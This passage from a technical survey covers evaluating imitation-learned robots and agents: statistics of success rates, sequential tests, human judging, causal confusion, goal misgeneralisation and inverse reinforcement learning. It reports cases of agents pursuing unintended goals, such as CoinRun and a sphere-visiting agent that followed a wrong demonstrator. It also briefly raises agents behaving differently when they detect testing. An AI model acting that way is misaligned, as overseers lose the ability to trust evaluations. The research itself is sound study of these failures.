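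Repeating runs from the same few starting positions adds less information than it seems to. In another of Snyder and colleagues' tests, a robot tried to fold a towel ten times from each of five starting positions. If success depends mostly on the position, those 50 runs reveal little more about other positions than one run from each of the five would.

### What 40 runs can show

Suppose an agent succeeds in 37 of 40 independent runs, or 92.5%. For a 95% confidence interval, the engineer keeps every true success rate $p$ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate:

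$$|0.925 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{40}}.$$

This result is compatible with true success rates from about 80% to 97%, so the agent might fail once in 5 runs or once in 30. With only ten runs, as for most of Cowling's checkpoints, seven successes are compatible with rates from 40% to 89%. For success rates near 50%, the margin of error with $n$ runs is roughly $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 runs give a margin of about 10 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

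The formula breaks down when there are no failures, but the limit on the failure rate can then be calculated directly. An agent that fails 3% of the time has a $0.97^{100}$ chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, which is about 5%. A perfect record over 100 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so an engineer needs around 3,000 such runs to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

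### Why stopping at a good result misleads

Engineers comparing a new policy with an old one will get too many false alarms if they apply an ordinary significance test every few runs and stop once the difference is statistically significant. If the policies are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one is about 19%, and an engineer who never stops checking will eventually get one.

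Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, limits the total risk over all the checks. The engineer chooses a maximum number of runs in advance, such as 50 per policy. STEP divides the 5% risk among the checks, allowing 0.1 percentage points for each. A program calculates how likely each pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good, and uses this to decide which pairs justify stopping.

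In the towel test, the policy succeeded in 56% of runs after 10,000 training steps and 92% after 80,000. The experimenters ran each version 50 times, but STEP would have stopped after 19. The two versions differed by only 16% in held-out action error, which gave little indication of such a large improvement.

Distinguishing similar success rates takes far more runs. A robot model called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 runs when a fifth of the scenes contained other objects, and in 59 of 100 when two fifths did. STEP gave no conclusive result on whether the extra objects affected success. If those were the true success rates, a confident answer would require allowing up to about 500 runs in each condition. Finding no difference between two policies is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good, especially with the usual few dozen runs.

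Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task that the robot completed. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of runs, it multiplies the evidence by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}),$$

where $r$ is a policy's score and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed before the two runs take place. The engineer declares the new policy better if the evidence reaches 20.

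The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore check after every run and still have at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better. If $\xi$ is 0.5 and the new policy always scores 0.8 to the old one's 0.4, the evidence grows by 20% with each pair of runs and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

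The researchers applied both methods to existing results from five simulated tasks and five on real robots. The table gives the total number of runs for both policies.

| Setting | Fixed number of runs | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Most of N-SCORE's advantage comes from partial credit. On an apple-cutting task, 29 real runs per policy were enough to separate the policies using partial credit, while 50 were not enough using success rate. However, a policy can make more progress on average without finishing more often, so partial credit may be the wrong measure for teachers who care only about finished tasks.

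### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated runs are cheap, but simulators get details such as friction and lighting wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to measure and correct the error. They test the robot in $n$ situations both in reality and in simulation, then simulate $N$ more. If $Y_i$ is the real score in a situation and $f_i$ the simulated one, their estimate of the average real score is

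$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the simulated scores average 0.70, but in the situations tested both ways, the real scores average 0.08 lower than the simulated ones. The estimate is then 0.62.

With enough simulated runs, the first term has almost no random error, and most of the uncertainty comes from the gap between real and simulated scores. The method therefore helps only if that gap varies less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation between them above 0.5.

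Badithela and colleagues tested a robot that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, giving it other objects instead. Its real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. Reaching the same precision with simulation took about 25% fewer hardware tests than without it. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. When the researchers left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation stopped helping.

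The guarantee also assumes that the simulated and real situations come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate library of 3D models, filtered to resemble the real ones, so the intervals may be somewhat less reliable than the theory implies.

### Reaching the goal by a route the teacher would reject

Suppose the parcel robot reaches the parcel in 95 of 100 runs, but in 12 of those it cuts across a walkway that its teachers always avoided. Its success rate is 95%, but it did what they wanted in only 83 runs. The teachers can catch these violations by checking each full trajectory for entry into the walkway. They should report violations separately, because a high average score could hide them. By the earlier arithmetic, 100 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of nearly 3%.

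Constraint checks cover only the rules that somebody wrote down. If the only rule is to avoid the walkway, a robot that does so but scrapes along the shelves would pass.

Partial scores also distinguish between failures, which a success count treats alike. Badithela and colleagues gave a run 0 if the robot never grasped the object, 0.25 if the object slipped, 0.5 for a secure grasp, 0.75 if the robot carried the object to the right place but failed to release it properly, and 1 for success. A robot that always fails at the release scores 0.75 and one that never moves scores 0, though both have a success rate of zero.

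An average score can still be ambiguous. A robot that averages 0.5 might grasp the object every time and get no further, or it might succeed in half its runs and never move in the rest. Counting how many runs end in each kind of failure distinguishes the two and often suggests a remedy. In Cowling's study, for example, the counts showed that SmolVLA's main problem was starting to move.

### Tasks that only people can judge

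The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set four tasks in the video game Minecraft, none of which had a programmed measure of success. One task was to make a waterfall and take a good picture of it. Another was to build a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging the village. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose which agent did better, and the organisers converted these choices into ratings, much as in chess.

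*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 results on a scale where 0 is average. Two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning agent 0.73, a behaviour-cloning baseline −0.32, and an agent that acted at random −1.35. A ranking of the agents alone would not have shown how far the winner was from human performance. The ratings also measure only behaviour. The winning team, GoUp, had written much of its agent's strategy by hand, so its score is not evidence that the agent had learned the strategy from demonstrations.

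Judges also answered specific questions about each pair of videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) collected 3,049 such comparisons in *BEDD*, over 273 hours of judging. GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as reliably as the human players, but the judges rated it much lower on its choice of location and the quality of its picture, which a count of successful waterfalls would not have measured.

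How much judges agree depends on what they are comparing. In Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues' *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), people watched pairs of videos of a character moving through a video game and chose the one more likely to show a human player. They were right 84% of the time against one agent and 77% against another, and the majority was right for every pair. Comparing the two agents with each other was harder. Two groups of 30 judges preferred the first agent, one 78% of the time and the other 62%. If a 62% preference applied equally to every pair of videos, two randomly chosen judges would agree only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

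Both agents reached their destinations reliably, so the judges were responding to something other than success. A follow-up by Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), *Navigates Like Me*, added a third agent, trained with penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal. The typical judge identified the human player in 83% of pairs with either original agent, but in only 50% of pairs with the new one, no better than chance.

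Teachers do not always want the agent to look human. A judge looking for human-like driving may approve of a car that rolls through a stop sign, which should not pass if the teachers want legal driving. The teachers therefore have to tell judges what the intended policy is, and the videos have to show the behavior relevant to that policy.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies pairwise judgement to real robots. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons among seven policies. For each comparison, the evaluator chose a task and scene, then ran two policies from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the policy they preferred and explained why. The researchers also ran every policy on every task to obtain a reference ranking. The pairwise ranking was closer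 to this reference than the ranking from a conventional centralised evaluation was. However, the pairwise ranking reflects performance on tasks the evaluators chose, which may not be the tasks the teachers care about.

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. The model describes each of two videos, covering qualities such as smoothness and progress, and then compares the descriptions. Wang and colleagues report that its choices agree with people's preferences and reveal differences between policies that success counts miss. But the comparison can't account for a fault that the model left out of its description. The videos also come from a simulator, and each policy is retrained on simulated data before it is recorded. The retrained policies' average success rates were within 5 percentage points of those of the originals on a real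 robot, but retraining may have removed a fault that the original policy still has.

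## Changing the situation to separate rival explanations

A judge who watches a thousand runs with the parcel in the north-east corner can't tell whether the robot is heading for the parcel or the corner. The teachers can find out by moving the parcel. More generally, they can list the policies or goals that fit the demonstrations, find a situation where these would lead to different actions, and run the agent there.

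### Moving the parcel

If the teachers move the parcel to the south-east corner, they also have to choose the robot's starting cell carefully. From the centre, a robot seeking the parcel goes south or east and a robot seeking the north-east corner goes north or east, so a first move east fits both. From the middle of the east wall, the parcel-seeking robot goes south and the corner-seeking robot goes north.

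A few runs in which the two kinds of robot should make different first moves provide more evidence than any number of runs in which they should make the same one. Suppose each kind makes its expected first move 90% of the time and the opposite move 10% of the time. A first move south is nine times as likely from a parcel-seeker as from a corner-seeker, and three independent runs that all start south are 729 times as likely. When the parcel is in its usual corner, both kinds should make the same first move, so the likelihood ratio stays at one.

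If the robot goes to neither place and instead freezes or wanders, both explanations look wrong, and it may have no goal that carries over to the new layout. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing a run's probability if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary policy. On a small grid, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the agent was pursuing a goal in a run that went to the goal's old position, and about 7% in a run that got stuck after a change of starting position. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

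A robot that goes to the old corner may still have the right goal, since the south-east corner might be too dark for its camera to pick out the parcel. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires evidence that the agent can do the intended task in the new situation, for example that it learns to do so after only a little extra training there.

### Causal confusion

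Rival policies can also respond to different features of a situation. *Causal confusion* is reliance on a feature that accompanies the right action in the data but is not the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict most of the braking in the recordings from the light alone, and it will do equally well on held-out recordings. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the clone has braked, so the clone may never start braking for a pedestrian. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to rely on its view of the road, so it drives better.

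De Haan and colleagues produced the effect illustrated by the car in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They let some clones see the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. All the clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, adding the number improved the held-out loss but worsened the game score.

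Dequan Wang and colleagues trained agents to drive in scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of the agents could see the car's recent path.

| | Recent path visible | Recent path hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The agents that saw the path predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove much worse. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, since it would have made the held-out predictions worse too. However, the collision counts varied a lot, and the comparison does not show what in the path misled the agents.

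### Switching inputs on and off

An engineer who suspects that the clone brakes in response to the brake light can take a recorded frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light on, edit the image to turn the light off, and check whether the clone still brakes. A human driver would brake in both cases.

de Haan and colleagues automate the search for suspects. If the agent sees $n$ features, and each one either influences the demonstrator's action or does not, there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. They train a single network to cover all of them by hiding a random set of features in each training example:

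$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G).$$

Here $X$ is the list of features and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the network may use. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists item by item, which sets the other features to zero. If the features are the pedestrian and the light, the network contains four policies, which use both features, only the pedestrian, only the light, or neither.

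The engineer can choose among the policies by running them and recording the total reward of each run. Alternatively, the engineer can find the states where the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the graph that best predicts the answers. Trying every graph would take too long, so the method weights each feature by how much it seems to help and updates the weights as results come in.

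In the two control tasks, running the policies identified the correct graph within tens of runs, while GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on one of them. Asking the expert also identified the correct graph, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. In Pong, where 30 features give about a billion possible graphs, running the policies removed the harm caused by the extra number. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with an expert predicts the score imperfectly.

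The method needs features that correspond to separate things in the world. Mixing the features together in one task lowered the reward after expert questions from −140 to −165. The method also needs either a reward or new answers from the expert, because the original demonstrations fit several graphs equally well.

### Repeating the last action

A single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, so engineers often give an agent several recent frames, but these can also reveal what the driver just did. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green and accelerates in every frame after that. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in all frames but one, yet it would never start moving if it drove the car itself.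 The researchers expect this *copycat problem* when successive actions are strongly correlated and the agent can infer past actions from its observations.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict an agent's next action using only its previous nine actions. In all six simulated control tasks, the clone was easier to predict than the expert. On the humanoid task, for example, the squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Across the tasks, the clones that were most predictable relative to their experts tended to earn the least reward.

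High predictability does not prove that a clone is copying its previous action, since the clone may just smooth out random variation in the expert's actions. But some failures looked very much like copying. One simulated walker fell because its right knee kept repeating its last movement, and some simulated runners never left their resting position. Wen and colleagues improved performance by training the clone to discard information about the previous action unless it helped predict the next one.

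Cowling's motionless arms resembled the closely related *inertia problem*. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driving policy that sees the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. An engineer could test for this by showing the policy the same green light and clear road twice, once with the speed input set to zero and once with it set to walking pace. If the policy accelerates only in the second case, it is relying on the speed.

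### What the demonstrator could see

Sometimes the demonstrator acts on information that the agent does not have. For example, a driver can check the mirrors before changing lanes, but an agent with only a forward camera can't see a car alongside. Suppose the camera's view is the same at 1,000 moments, and the next lane is occupied at 100 of them. The driver changes lanes only at the other 900. An agent that matches this behaviour as well as its camera allows will change lanes 90% of the time whether or not the lane is free, so it will move into an occupied lane about 90 times.

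An engineer can expose the problem by putting a car alongside the agent's in half the test runs while keeping the forward view unchanged. If the agent's inputs are the same with and without that car, its action probabilities must be too, so more demonstrations won't help. This agent can't follow the intended policy and needs another sensor. Earlier frames might help if they showed the other car before it left the camera's view, but they could also reveal a past action for the agent to copy.

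### Recent tests with robots and cars

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always has a bowl beside it. For linear policies, they prove that more demonstrations of this kind can't tell the robot which object matters. Let each row of a matrix $Z$ hold what the robot sees at one moment, let $U$ hold the demonstrated actions, and let $W^*$ be the weights the demonstrator uses, so that $U = ZW^*$. If some inputs always move together, there is a nonzero $V$ for which $ZV = 0$. Then

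$$Z(W^* + V) = ZW^* = U,$$

so the wrong weights fit every demonstration perfectly. Suppose the cup and bowl always have the same position along the table. The robot could reach for the cup's position, the bowl's position or the average of the two, and all three rules fit. If someone then moves the cup 20 cm along the table and leaves the bowl, the three rules miss by 0, 20 and 10 cm.

In one method, teachers attach markers to the objects that matter and name them aloud during the demonstrations. Training then hides the rest of the image. In one simulated task, the demonstrations had a red block on the left or right of a table, and the test also put it in the centre. With 120 demonstrations, this method almost always succeeded in the centre, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller in familiar positions, where this method succeeded over 80% of the time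 and the alternatives over 50%. The markers may not explain the whole difference, because the method also trained on extra images of the scene in random arrangements, labelled with the block's position.

In a user study, ten people each spent up to five minutes teaching a real robot arm with markers and speech, and up to five minutes teaching it without them. The arm had to put a cup under a coffee machine, which was in an unfamiliar place in a third of the tests. It succeeded in over 77% of tests with the method that used markers and speech, compared with about 40% with ordinary behavior cloning, which used slightly more demonstrations.

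Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested a driving planner trained to imitate Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They kept the same second of past driving but changed the destination, for example to one that required a left turn where the recorded driver went straight. The planner reached 51% of the original destinations and 21% of the changed ones. Copying is not the only possible explanation for the drop, because the planner produced six possible paths and followed the most probable one without considering the destination. When they had it follow the path that ended nearest the destination instead, it reached 31%.

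A version that added reinforcement learning reached 50% of the changed destinations, but it crashed or left the road in nearly half of the scenarios, up from about a quarter. The imitation planner most often failed by getting stuck.

Guo and colleagues study a robot whose main model stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it. When an operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the main model's action $a_b$. It seems natural to give the small network $a_b$ as an input, but they argue that this causes confusion. If the network's correction is $\Delta$, its error is

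$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h.$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs $a_b + \Delta$ to imitate the operator. The small network takes $a_b$ as an input, so it can cancel the main model's action exactly. If it does, it has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections.

In a simulated task of sticking a pad onto a target, the main model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the small network raised this to 95% when $a_b$ was not an input, and lowered it to 40% when it was. The paper seems to have used 40 runs per version, ten at each of four target positions. With that many runs, the gap between 95% and 40% is far too large to be chance, but the drop from 57.5% to 40% could be.

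The proof doesn't fully explain the experimental result. The main model computes its action $a_b$ from much the same images that the small network sees, so an unrestricted network could reconstruct most of $a_b$ and cancel it even without receiving it as an input. Leaving out $a_b$ presumably helps because a small network can't easily do this.

### Confusion or distribution shift?

de Haan and colleagues argue that failures which other researchers attribute to distribution shift are often due to causal confusion. According to Guo and colleagues, Spencer and colleagues (2021) rejected this and blamed a shift driven by feedback from the agent's own actions. On either account, the agent's actions change what it sees next. The disagreement is about whether the agent has learned the wrong cue or has too little data about the states its mistakes lead to.

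Seeing its previous action gives the clone a misleading cue but also feeds each mistake back into its next input, so the experiments with that action do not separate the two explanations. The success of DAgger would not separate them either, because the expert's answers in the learner's own states both break the false correlation and fill the gap in the data.

Editing only the brake light in a familiar frame tests more directly whether the agent relies on it, because the agent's earlier mistakes can't affect the result. If the agent stops braking, it is relying on the light. Someone who favours distribution shift as the explanation could still reply that the recordings contain few frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. The dispute therefore seems to be partly about what to call the problem. It still affects what engineers try first, since reliance on the light suggests hiding inputs,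 while distribution shift suggests collecting more data.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known examples of this *goal misgeneralisation* come from reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrations.

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

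This ruled out "get the coin", but "move right" and "go to the wall" both still fitted the agent's behaviour. To separate them, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and carried on to the right. The experimenters acknowledge that other goals may also fit this behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

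Shah and colleagues describe another agent trained by reinforcement learning, which had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, another character often demonstrated the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then replaced this character with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new character despite the penalties and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, although its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had just received.

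"Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the demonstrator" led to the same behaviour until the demonstrator visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway while still navigating well, so this was a failure of its goal. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of its capabilities.

The same paper has an example that is closer to imitation because it doesn't use reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once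 it knew all the values. Both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question first" fit all ten examples.

These cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is, and Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their cases to produce it. The evidence from reinforcement learning, like the example of the mouse that ignored the cheese, applies to imitation only by analogy.

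### Searching for the revealing situation

Situations where the goals lead to different behavior may be too rare in training to affect what the agent learns. Suppose the parcel is away from its usual corner in 1% of training layouts, and a robot that always goes to that corner scores 0 in those layouts and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce such a robot.

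Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. As a remedy, they consider training against an adversary that picks the layouts. It looks for high *regret*, which for a policy $\pi$ in layout $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

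If the robot always sought the corner, the adversary would always move the parcel, and the robot's average loss would rise from 0.01 to 1. The paper proves that if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for every mix of layouts the adversary can choose.

Practical versions fall short of this guarantee. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, ordinary training produced agents that sought the corner rather than the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. All the regret-based methods learned to seek the cheese when it was elsewhere in 1% of them. The strongest method calculated the best possible return for each maze exactly, and it was robust in all three of the paper's environments even when only one training maze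 in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. Engineers usually have to estimate that return, and one method that relied on estimates did worse than ordinary training in an environment with keys and chests.

An engineer could test a finished imitation agent with a similar search for the layouts in which it falls furthest short. This might reveal a rival goal that nobody had listed. The search requires a reward that is still correct in strange layouts, and it covers only the layouts the simulator can produce.

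### Predicting choices that nobody tested

Testing is more useful if results in some new situations predict results in others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in toy mazes. They trained each agent by reinforcement learning to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of the agents a second time with another object. They tested every agent in 276 new kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs.

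A separate Bradley–Terry model for each agent gave every object a score and predicted the agent's choices from the scores. When fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, the models correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging, because 24 scores summarise 276 comparisons fairly well and nothing in the training required the agents' choices to be so consistent.

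Goals learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second, so an engineer who knew only about the last stage would have mispredicted some choices. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. So an engineer can't assume that a new agent will favour the same features as one that someone else has tested.

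### What a passed test rules out

If the parcel robot succeeds from every starting cell with the parcel in every possible place, it is not heading for a fixed corner. But if every parcel in the recordings and tests was a brown box, "go to the brown box" explains the robot's behavior as well as "go to the parcel". Teachers who think of this can test the robot with a white parcel and leave an empty brown box on the floor. If the robot goes to the white parcel, they have ruled out that explanation too, but there may be others they haven't thought of.

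Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world never change during training, and that it is hard to anticipate which will matter. If the teachers can name 20 such features, each with two possible values, changing them one at a time takes 20 tests. But an agent might go wrong only when two features change together, and testing every combination takes over a million tests. None of these tests would expose an agent that behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

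## Inferring the reward behind the demonstrations

To test an agent in a new situation, teachers have to know what they would want it to do there. This is obvious when a parcel has moved, but it may not be in a hospital or on a busy road. Inverse reinforcement learning offers a way to work it out, by inferring a reward from the demonstrations that can also be applied to situations nobody demonstrated. An engineer can use this reward to train a new agent or to judge one that learned by cloning. Both uses require demonstrations that narrow down the possible rewards enough to settle what the agent should do in the new situation.

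Economists use the same approach to predict the effects of unprecedented policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past data were little help in predicting how people would respond to a lower one. The researchers inferred people's preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. The largest known published application, according to the survey, is in Google Maps. Engineers there inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Google can compare its suggestions with the routes people then take, but nobody can check the Danish simulation until the tax changes.

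### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Suppose a robot works in three rooms in a row: a hall, a corridor and a parcel room. It can go east or west. If it goes west from the hall, it hits a wall and stays in the hall. The run ends when it enters the parcel room. The demonstrator always goes east.

Ng and Russell's formulation from 2000 looks for a reward under which the demonstrator never had a better option. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator takes $a^*$ in state $s$, the reward must satisfy

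$$Q(s,a^*) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

A reward of 1 for entering the parcel room satisfies this in both the hall and the corridor. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, since it makes both sides zero.

Early methods avoided this by choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but people's actual rewards need not have the widest margin. These methods also handle mistakes badly. If the demonstrator goes west from the corridor just once, the only rewards that fit make east and west both optimal there.

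### Maximum entropy inference

Maximum entropy methods instead assume a demonstrator who usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one. They model this person as maximising reward plus a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, in their actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the behaviour that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big], \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

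Here $Q$ includes the later entropy bonuses, and $s'$ is the next state. If there are two actions and one has a $Q$ value 2 higher, the demonstrator takes it $e^2$ times as often as the other, or about 88% of the time.

Inference then goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the reward, such as zero everywhere.
2. Apply the first equation repeatedly until the $Q$ values settle, then use the second to get the policy.
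3. Work out how often this policy visits each state and takes each action there.
4. Raise the reward wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the policy does, and lower it wherever the demonstrator goes less often.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the visits match.

A reward of zero no longer fits, because it predicts a robot that wanders aimlessly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the difference in visits in step 4 is the slope of the training loss, and that this loss is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

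When the policy's visits match the demonstrator's, the two have the same occupancy measure. This is good evidence about the policy, though an engineer could get the same kind of evidence by comparing visits directly, and it does not show that the inferred reward is right.

Kang also proves that a standard model in economics leads to the same equations from a different assumption. In that model people always choose their best option, but each option has a random extra value that the economist can't see. An observer therefore can't tell from recordings whether a demonstrator varies at random or has a hidden reason for each choice.

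### When is an ambiguous reward good enough?

Demonstrations may not have to identify a single reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what a source of data reveals with what its user needs. Let $f(R)$ be the data that reward $R$ would produce with unlimited recording, and $g(R)$ the thing the user wants to compute, such as the best policy in a particular building. The data are good enough if

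$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. In other words, all rewards that the data can't tell apart must serve the purpose equally well.

To apply this test to demonstrations, one has to know which changes to a reward leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same. *Potential shaping* gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

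$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

States where a run ends have zero potential. The robot gains a state's discounted potential when it enters and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. The total discounted reward of every run from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of those runs stays the same.

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose that going east from the corridor works 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot slips and stays put. A reward of 1 given only for getting through averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 4 given only for slipping. Both rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour in that building.

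Skalse and colleagues prove that, for two standard models of a noisy demonstrator, including maximum entropy, the policy determines the reward up to exactly these two changes. A perfect demonstrator reveals less, because always going east shows only that east is better. If a demonstrator goes east 71% of the time, and their mistakes follow the assumed pattern, we can also infer roughly how much better it is.

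### Two rewards for three rooms

In the three-room building without slipping, give the corridor a potential of 1 and the other rooms 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping turns a reward for reaching the parcel into one for reaching the corridor:

| Move | Parcel reward | Corridor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, west (stays in the hall) | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, east (to the corridor) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Corridor, west (to the hall) | 0 | −1 |
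| Corridor, east (to the parcel room) | 1 | 0 |

The corridor reward gives nothing for the parcel, but the best policy under either reward is to go east twice, for a total of 0.9 from the hall. In the corridor, going east is worth 1 and going west is worth 0.81 under the parcel reward, compared with 0 and −0.19 under the corridor reward. Under both rewards, east is better by 0.19 in the corridor and by 0.09 in the hall.

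A demonstrator who chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{10Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value under the best policy, goes east 71% of the time in the hall and 87% of the time in the corridor under either reward. More recordings from this building therefore can't show which reward is right. The ambiguity is harmless if the robot will only work in this building.

### When the building changes

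Now suppose the robot moves to a building where the hall's east door is locked, but a west door leads straight to the parcel room. Going east leaves it in the hall. A robot with the intended reward goes west and gets the parcel in one move.

If the learned reward assigns a value to each action in each room, as in the table, the corridor reward still gives 0.9 for going east from the hall. A robot that pushes at the locked door forever receives a discounted total reward of 9. Going west gives no reward, so the robot never fetches the parcel.

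Potential shaping would have been harmless here if the reward had depended on where the robot actually went. The term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ would then give no reward for staying in the hall, and shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics with the same discount. The problem arises when the reward for an action depends on where that action used to lead.

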